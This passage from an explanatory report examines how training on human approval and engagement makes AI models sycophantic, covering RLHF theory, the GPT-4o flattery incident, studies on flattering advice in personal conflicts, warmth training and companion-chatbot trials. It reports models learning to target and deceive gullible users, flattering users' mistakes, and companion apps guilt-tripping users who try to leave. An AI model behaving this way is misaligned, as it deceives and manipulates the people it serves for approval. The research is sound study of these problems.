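| Raters prefer the candid reply 60% of the time | 1 to 58 | 2% |

If the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model favours neither kind of response, the trained assistant reproduces the raters' split between them. Any lower weight exaggerates the split in whichever direction it leans, so raters with a mild preference for candour would produce a very candid assistant.

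The 60% could also come from a divided group. If 60 of every 100 raters always want an ally and the other 40 always want the question about the sister, the preference model learns the same gap, and nearly everyone gets A. A novelist who wants harsh criticism gets praise because most raters prefer it, unless her message shows what she wants.

### When agreement earns a higher score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about users who hold a false belief. Training makes a model agree with these users more often exactly when agreement is positively correlated with high scores among the replies the starting model would give. If training is light, the condition is simply that replies that agree score higher on average than replies that correct the user.

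Those averages may not tilt towards agreement even when most raters favour it, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten different corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply to nine of them 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which explains the mistake especially well, 99% of the time. The average gap in score is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

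To find out how common the tilt is, the team took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

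On most of these questions, optimising for the scores pushed the model toward the truth. But all of them had correct answers that a rater could know or look up. People rating a conversation about whether the user was fair to her sister have no such answer to check, so they have less evidence to weigh against the appeal of agreement. Even on the factual questions, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after full reinforcement learning than before it.

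Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. It can feel more supportive, and a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the agreeing reply is correct. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Users rate replies to their own messages when they press thumbs-up, and someone rating advice about her own quarrel already holds the view of it that she gave in her message.

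The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the quarrel example the penalty would be 0.41, which cancels A's advantage and leaves flattery at its starting level of 50%. The team has not tested this in a full training run. The correction would need a reliable way to detect unjustified agreement, which is hard when a reply agrees only through what it emphasises.

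### Training on users' own ratings

Researchers had warned about training on users' ratings before a large company had problems with it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do things that would harm them, and the models learned to give it. When only a small minority of users rewarded such replies, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. Language models played the users, and the user profiles contained hints about who was gullible, so the study shows what such training can produce but not how often it would happen with real people.

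OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

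The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery scores 0.3 below candour on the primary signal but 0.4 above it on users' ratings. Suppose also that the model starts out equally likely to flatter or be candid, and that the penalty weight is the same as before. If the ratings count at half weight, flattery scores 0.1 lower overall, and 27% of replies are flattering. If they count at full weight, flattery scores 0.1 higher, and the share rises to 73%.

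Before OpenAI launched the new version, its standard evaluations looked good, none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good.

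These accounts are better evidence about testing than about training. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. But test users did approve of a version that the company withdrew within days. Feedback from a much larger group of users helped staff notice the problem over the weekend, so approval still had some use as a warning.

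### What flattery does in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts much like the one between the sisters. They measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants on how endorsement affects people. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

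On 3,027 requests for general advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. On 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

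The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an example from the study in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 51% figure from Reddit could reflect poor judgment as well as a bias toward the user. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, the models had to reply with only a verdict, so a model that answered at random would have cleared half the posters. The comparison on general advice is better evidence of a bias because it has a human baseline. Its endorsement rates cover only replies that took an explicit stand, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies to the advice questions.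 But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies as well.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being one of four Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In all three experiments, participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

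| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

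Participants still preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". A company that trained on these ratings would reward replies that left people more sure of themselves and less willing to reconcile. As the 98% example shows, even a small preference can have a large effect.

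The experiments are a limited guide to choosing between A and B. The critical version of the model condemned what participants had done, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. There was no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. None of the versions comforted participants and asked about the other person, as B does, so the results also can't show whether people would rate B as low as the condemning replies.

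The other limit is that nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and for them, being less willing to apologise is no loss. The effect is easier to call harmful in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had blamed the poster. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show what months of such replies would do.

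Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and developers have since released many newer ones. Anthropic's 2026 figures for relationship conversations aren't comparable to the 51%, because they use a different definition and Anthropic was reporting on its own models. Still, the halved rate for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can reduce the problem by training against it.

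### Approval and regret

People who use assistants in their own time also tend to approve of replies that may mislead them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the transcripts. They were looking for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from the facts or from her own values:

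- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms a false or unfounded belief, for example that relatives are conspiring against the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, for example whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

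Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

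When Claude distorted reality, it most often validated what the user already believed, and it seldom invented facts. Users usually asked for the validation and then built on it. Claude sometimes called users' romantic partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, which goes further than reply A.

These rates are rough. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. Mistaking a mild case for a moderate one would still count as within one level, but it would change the 8%.

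Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received an above-average share of thumbs-ups. Users at least did not seem to mind these conversations, though people who seek validation may be more generous raters, and the data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

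The pattern changed when the transcript showed that harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message Claude wrote and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations in which people had acted against their values, or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, received far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But conversations in which people had come to believe something false still received more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

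Immediate approval can therefore reflect regret only if the user discovers the mistake and returns to the conversation to rate it. Suppose the assistant drafts a cruel message to the user's sister and the user sends it. The user may regret it by morning and press thumbs-down. If the assistant instead persuades her that her sister is a narcissist, she may never find out that this was unfair, and her ratings will stay high. A later survey that measured only her satisfaction could miss this too.

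The same paper contains evidence that training on human preferences need not copy users' tastes. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out replies that distort people's beliefs, judgments or actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection barely changed the share of problematic replies, because the gap in score in the earlier formula was close to zero.

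That is better than thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, perhaps because the preference model's training covered honesty and harm as well as approval. But it also means a standard preference model does little to correct an assistant that already gives such replies. The prompts were artificial and the classifier was noisy, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

Some of these users may have wanted to defer to the assistant and been right to do so. A person who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have one written for her, and critics of wellbeing targets would say the choice is hers. Sharma and colleagues count such a case only as potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows whether the message expressed what she valued.

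### Warmth without endorsement

Reply B is warm, but it doesn't tell the user she was right. In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested whether warmth matters by itself. They gave some participants a verdict in the voice of a close friend and others the same verdict in a neutral, machine-like voice. The tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, but the verdict itself made a large difference. So in principle, a developer could build an assistant that comforts users without telling them they were right.

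Training a model to be warm can make it more likely to endorse false claims. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the model's replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and then asked them questions with known answers.

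Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 on the same questions without personal remarks. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap.

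Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, not retraining itself, caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. The final paper's title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is more cautious than the preprint's, which suits results that varied with the method.

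This training taught the models only to sound kinder and never rewarded approval, yet they became more likely to agree with mistakes. The researchers point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model that has learned from human writing may have learned to associate kindness with softening the truth. If so, raters who only wanted a kinder tone could end up with an assistant that agrees too much.

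The association may depend on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied how warmth also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful material. They rewrote the users in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. This reduced the problem in tests on four models. They didn't study accuracy or flattery, but the same approach might help with those if the examples showed the assistant comforting an upset user while also correcting her factual error.

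A developer who tries this would need to test it on people who are upset. In the warmth experiments, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on neutral questions, which was less than three-fifths of the drop when users said they were sad.

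## What optimising for engagement produces

Suppose the user who has quarrelled with her sister opens her assistant at eleven at night, gets what she came for within ten minutes, and is still typing at midnight. A developer who measures success by session length would count the extra fifty minutes as a success, but she may see them as lost sleep. People can use an assistant more while benefiting less, because how much they use it depends partly on how hard it is to stop.

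### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of an online platform that aims to make its users better off but can see only what they do. The paper compares the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. A well-meaning host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

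The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform, and correctly predicts how a visit will go on average. During the visit, the impulsive self reacts first to each item, such as a video or, for an assistant, one exchange of messages. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user carries on without thinking. The reflective self can end the session only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

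Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an exchange while the reflective self still wants to be there.
- W is what she would get from spending that time on something else, such as sleep.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) exchanges. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to her and still cost her W each. So

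session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she never opens the platform, and the session length is zero.

In this invented example, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five exchanges, each worth 2 more than sleep, for a total benefit of 10. The table shows what happens as the assistant becomes harder to leave.

| Chance that an exchange hooks her (p) | Average exchanges per session | Benefit per session |
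|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A developer who gradually raised p would see sessions lengthen, then abruptly lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that happens at 15 exchanges.

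If nothing hooks her and she wants all 14 exchanges in a session, perhaps because the assistant is teaching her something, the benefit to her is 28. The developer sees the same average session length whether the benefit is 28 or 1.

A style that makes exchanges harder to leave isn't always bad, because a livelier style might also make them more valuable. If v rises by the same amount as p, the benefit is 11.5 at a p of 0.5, up from the original 10, but it falls to 5.5 at a p of 0.9.

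Sessions can become longer and less useful even if no one is hooked. Suppose each exchange takes time that the user values at 1. If an assistant spreads its help over eight exchanges worth 2 each, instead of five worth 3 each, the net benefit drops from 10 to 8. The same thing happens when a lesson is spread over a series of videos, though one short video would have been enough.

In the model, only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Someone who shares Sugden's doubts about true preferences could ask why the self who planned to be asleep by eleven has more authority than the one enjoying herself at midnight.

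### Evidence from social media

People pay to restrain themselves, which suggests that the divided self is more than a convenient assumption. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, its use was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's.

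To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random group an optional tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. 89% of the group chose to use the tool, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

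Using social media less did not make people much happier. The payments raised an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, though the surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

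People can also overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it overall. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment conflicts with one assumption of the model, that the reflective self foresees how long she will stay. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Real users may therefore keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, so a developer can't rely on them to quit when it stops benefiting them.

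Optimising for engagement also affects which content people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with a timeline that put the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

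Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Asking people what they want can thus replace the problem with engagement with one also seen in approval training, where models learn to agree with users.

### What carries over to conversation

People could form a habit of using any product they find rewarding and always have within reach, and have trouble stopping. But a conversation stops unless the user writes back, while a feed keeps supplying posts without her doing anything. She therefore has more chances to consider whether she wants to continue a conversation, although an assistant can reduce them by ending every reply with a question or an offer.

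An assistant can also fit its output to one person far more closely than a feed can, because it writes each reply for that user instead of selecting from posts that other people have written. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a host who can bioengineer potato chips to maximise how many the guests eat, a comparison that fits an assistant better than it fits a feed.

The hostility on Twitter is less likely to carry over directly to assistants, because it came from public arguments between strangers. In a private conversation, the closest equivalent is probably an assistant that takes the user's side in a quarrel with her sister. Much of what people do with assistants also ends naturally when a task is done, such as filing a tax form.

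### Chatbots built to keep people talking

Some developers have openly optimised chatbots for engagement. An early example is Chai Research, which runs a platform of social chatbots. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company generated labels automatically from users' interactions and trained a reward model on them. The chatbot then produced several replies to each message, and the reward model screened out the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method increased average conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

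In the worked example, a 70% increase would take the average session from 5 exchanges to 8.5. The benefit would rise from 10 to 17 if the reflective self wanted all the extra exchanges, but fall to 6.5 if they came only from moreishness. Chai's higher retention is some evidence for the first explanation, because a product that became less beneficial would not get more return visits from users who foresaw how each visit would go. But the model leaves out habit, which could also bring people back.

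The way some companion chatbots respond when people try to leave is harder to explain charitably. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. A GPT model played the user and, after the chatbot's fourth reply, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each app, and human coders checked them for manipulation.

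The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others asked more questions to press for an answer, or carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. The test is evidence of how the apps behave, but not of how people respond, because a model played the user. Such replies don't require a long relationship, since each conversation had barely begun.

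These tactics affect users at the moment when they have decided, on reflection, to stop. A user who stays another ten minutes out of guilt adds as much to session length as one who stays out of interest. The test can't show why the chatbots behave this way. A company could have trained them to do it, but a model playing a devoted character might also produce a reluctant goodbye because people write such characters that way.

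Less is public about how the makers of general-purpose assistants use retention. OpenAI's statements about return visits and time spent don't reveal how much retention counts when the company chooses between two versions of ChatGPT.

### Do people return to what helps them?

OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and there is a reasonable argument for this. People have other things to do and can easily switch to a rival assistant. Coming back also takes more time than pressing thumbs-up, so it is stronger evidence that a user finds the assistant useful.

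The model supports this argument under certain conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it has about the same value. Requests for help with spreadsheets and tax forms plausibly come close to the first condition, though late-night conversations about a quarrel may not. Return visits should also be a better guide to users' benefit than session length, because reflection has more influence on whether people open an app than on when they close it.

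Some of the social media evidence also supports the defence. About 42% of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought the opposite. Many people, then, seem to want to use their phones heavily.

The evidence about chatbots is less encouraging, but indirect. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study expected to return to the flattering model that had left them less willing to make amends, and many users in the Elon University poll felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots. Neither finding is a measure of behaviour, but both suggest that people can expect to return to something even if it isn't good for them.

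Good help can also remove a user's reason to return. Suppose that reply B, the comforting question about her sister, leads the user to make up with her sister after six nights, while reply A, the plain reassurance, brings her back on all 30. A then produces five times as many return visits that month. Over a year, B could produce more if she learned from it to trust the assistant with other decisions and grew tired of A. The defence is therefore stronger when developers measure retention over a longer period, although a user who has become dependent will also still be returning after a year.

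### Aiming at long-term value

Developers could keep using engagement data and check from time to time whether it still tracks benefit to users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys for this. Far fewer people answer surveys than leave behavioural data, so a platform could not easily train on the answers alone. But if changes that increase engagement tend to lower satisfaction in the surveys, the platform should rely less on engagement.

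If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the product is probably valuable but hard to stop using. A survey could also ask users directly about unwanted time. If a user says she wanted five exchanges and the logs record 14, the extra nine imply a p of 0.9. Zero unwanted time would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the assistant also achieves it.

Like a thumbs-up, a survey straight after a session captures only the user's immediate reaction. Developers who want to measure long-term value would have to ask again later, when the user has slept and perhaps talked to family.

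Another approach is to let people set their own limits, as Allcott and colleagues did for daily use. At a calm moment, the user could tell the assistant to end any conversation about the quarrel after twenty minutes. Because she chooses the limit, the objection that the assistant is being paternalistic mostly doesn't apply. But fewer people may use such limits than did in the experiment, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use.

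Reminders to take a break have a similar effect. In the model, a reminder is an item with little value and little pull that leaves the user's wish to talk almost unchanged. If the assistant replaces one exchange in ten with a reminder for the user whose p is 0.9, her average session shrinks from 14 items to about 10, and her benefit rises from 1 to about 5. For a user who never gets hooked, the same reminders would lower the benefit slightly, from 10 to about 9.4.

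### What the law restricts

Lawmakers have also required reminders, but much less frequent ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. If each exchange takes a minute, a 14-exchange session would end long before the first reminder was due. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which may include general-purpose assistants.

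According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an early version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Technology trade groups opposed that version, and the final law contains no such rule.

California addressed the subject again in a children's safety law that the governor approved on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, carries the text in *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies must by default limit children's chatbot use to an hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or flattering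 a child excessively.

The same law removes the existing duties toward minors and sets no later date for their removal. The three-hour break reminder will therefore probably lapse on 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect, six months before the time limits begin.

New York's first law on AI companions protects adults too. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. These notices don't suggest that users stop talking to the companion. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

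A stricter New York law for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from giving minors chatbots that flatter them, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. These rules would cover a chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old that her logging off hurts it.

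The law's rule on engagement prohibits only replies that optimise engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company could still train its chatbot to prolong sessions within those guardrails.

Another of its rules could make it harder for chatbots to help teenagers follow their own plans. A chatbot may not use personal matters that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a sixteen-year-old asks on Sunday to hear her sister's side the next time she is angry, the chatbot probably can't remind her of that request on Tuesday. Memory makes a chatbot better at keeping users engaged, but it also lets the chatbot follow their considered wishes when they are upset.

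None of these laws prohibits a company from optimising a chatbot for adults' engagement, but lawsuits might still hold a company liable for doing so. Allcott and colleagues cite a March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms. A court could, however, treat a chatbot's replies differently from a social media feed.

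## Trials of companionship and emotional conversation

Someone can use a chatbot every night for a month without becoming less lonely. Surveys of heavy users can't show whether chatbots help them, because lonely people may be the ones who talk to chatbots most. Randomised trials provide better evidence because chance decides who talks to which chatbot, and researchers have now run several, some lasting a month. Talking to a friendly chatbot seems to lift people's mood a little, but whether it makes them less lonely depends on how long the trial lasts and what the researchers compare the chatbot with.

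### Five doses of friendliness

The largest trials are by Kirk and colleagues, whose daily ratings appeared earlier as a measure of approval. They ran two in the spring of 2025, with 3,534 British adults in all, to test how people are affected when a model behaves more like a friend.

To vary this, they used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it processes text. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies. In one reply of each pair, the assistant sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or taking an interest in them, and in the other it stayed distant. They applied the vector to Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. Adding the full vector (a dose of +1) made the model very warm, and subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. The other doses were −0.5, 0 and +0.5, where 0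 left the model unchanged.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a friendlier or more tool-like style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations, and either discussions of personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debates about British policy. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

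In the first session, people rated the two warm models 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People gradually found the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same pace. Average ratings of helpfulness barely differed. A developer who compared the models after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

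The most appealing dose was +0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. The team also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were warmer, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.3, close to the dose that people found most engaging and became most attached to.

Participants who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. The warm models left them about 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale than the cold ones did, but this gain shrank over the weeks. At the end of the month, warmth had no detectable effect on scores for emotional health (based mainly on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (based on loneliness and contact with other people). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations.

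This is good evidence that a warmer model does little for loneliness or depression within a month. It is less decisive for a hedonist, who also counts the pleasant moments. If the extra 2.5 points lasted an hour, an average loss of 0.17 points over the other fifteen waking hours would cancel them. If one standard deviation of emotional health corresponds to 20 points of daily mood, the trial could have missed a lasting change of one point, about six times the loss needed to cancel the gain.

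Higher doses made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. In the team's tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trials used. People may have enjoyed the warm models partly because those models agreed with them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but not always. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stop seeking food, yet they still lick their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. People with an addiction, by contrast, crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. Parfit's imagined drug, which produces a craving every morning and no enjoyment, is an extreme case.

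Kirk and colleagues measured liking by the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting mainly by a weekly question about whether people felt sad that their conversations for the week were over. People with warm models agreed more strongly that they felt sad, by 6 points out of 100. Agreement rose by almost 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster for warm ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the model.

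Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. This may partly reflect the sadness people feel when any month-long daily habit ends, though some users of companion apps have grieved deeply when a company changed or closed the product.

Two other results suggest that wanting grew. Participants with warm models put their chance of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than those with cold ones, whereas a single session had no detectable effect on this a month later. When the main trial ended, people could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the model, which took time and earned them nothing. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session.

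The team then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month, which gave four profiles:

| Liking | Wanting | Profile | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | Satiation | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | Dependency | 23.0% |

The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the profiles depend only on the direction of each trend. A person whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by one point counts as showing dependency. The statistical method also pulls noisy individual trends toward the average. Since average sadness was rising, the method probably moved some people whose feelings had hardly changed into the "up" groups.

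Comparing the randomised groups avoids much of this problem, because the same method applied to all of them. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the dependency profile. For every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm model instead of political ones with a cold model, about one more did. Personal conversations with a warm model are the closest of these conditions to how people use companion chatbots.

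The largest group came to like and want the model more, a pattern that either a good friendship or the early weeks of a bad habit would produce.

### Attachment and addiction

The words "attachment" and "addiction" have stricter meanings in psychology than in most writing about chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which covered 12 studies. They conclude that people form bonds that matter to them with robots and chatbots, but that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

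In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness covers suffering at separation, and their questions about wanting to discuss problems with the model come close to covering turning to someone when distressed. Their results don't show that the model gave people the confidence to try new things.

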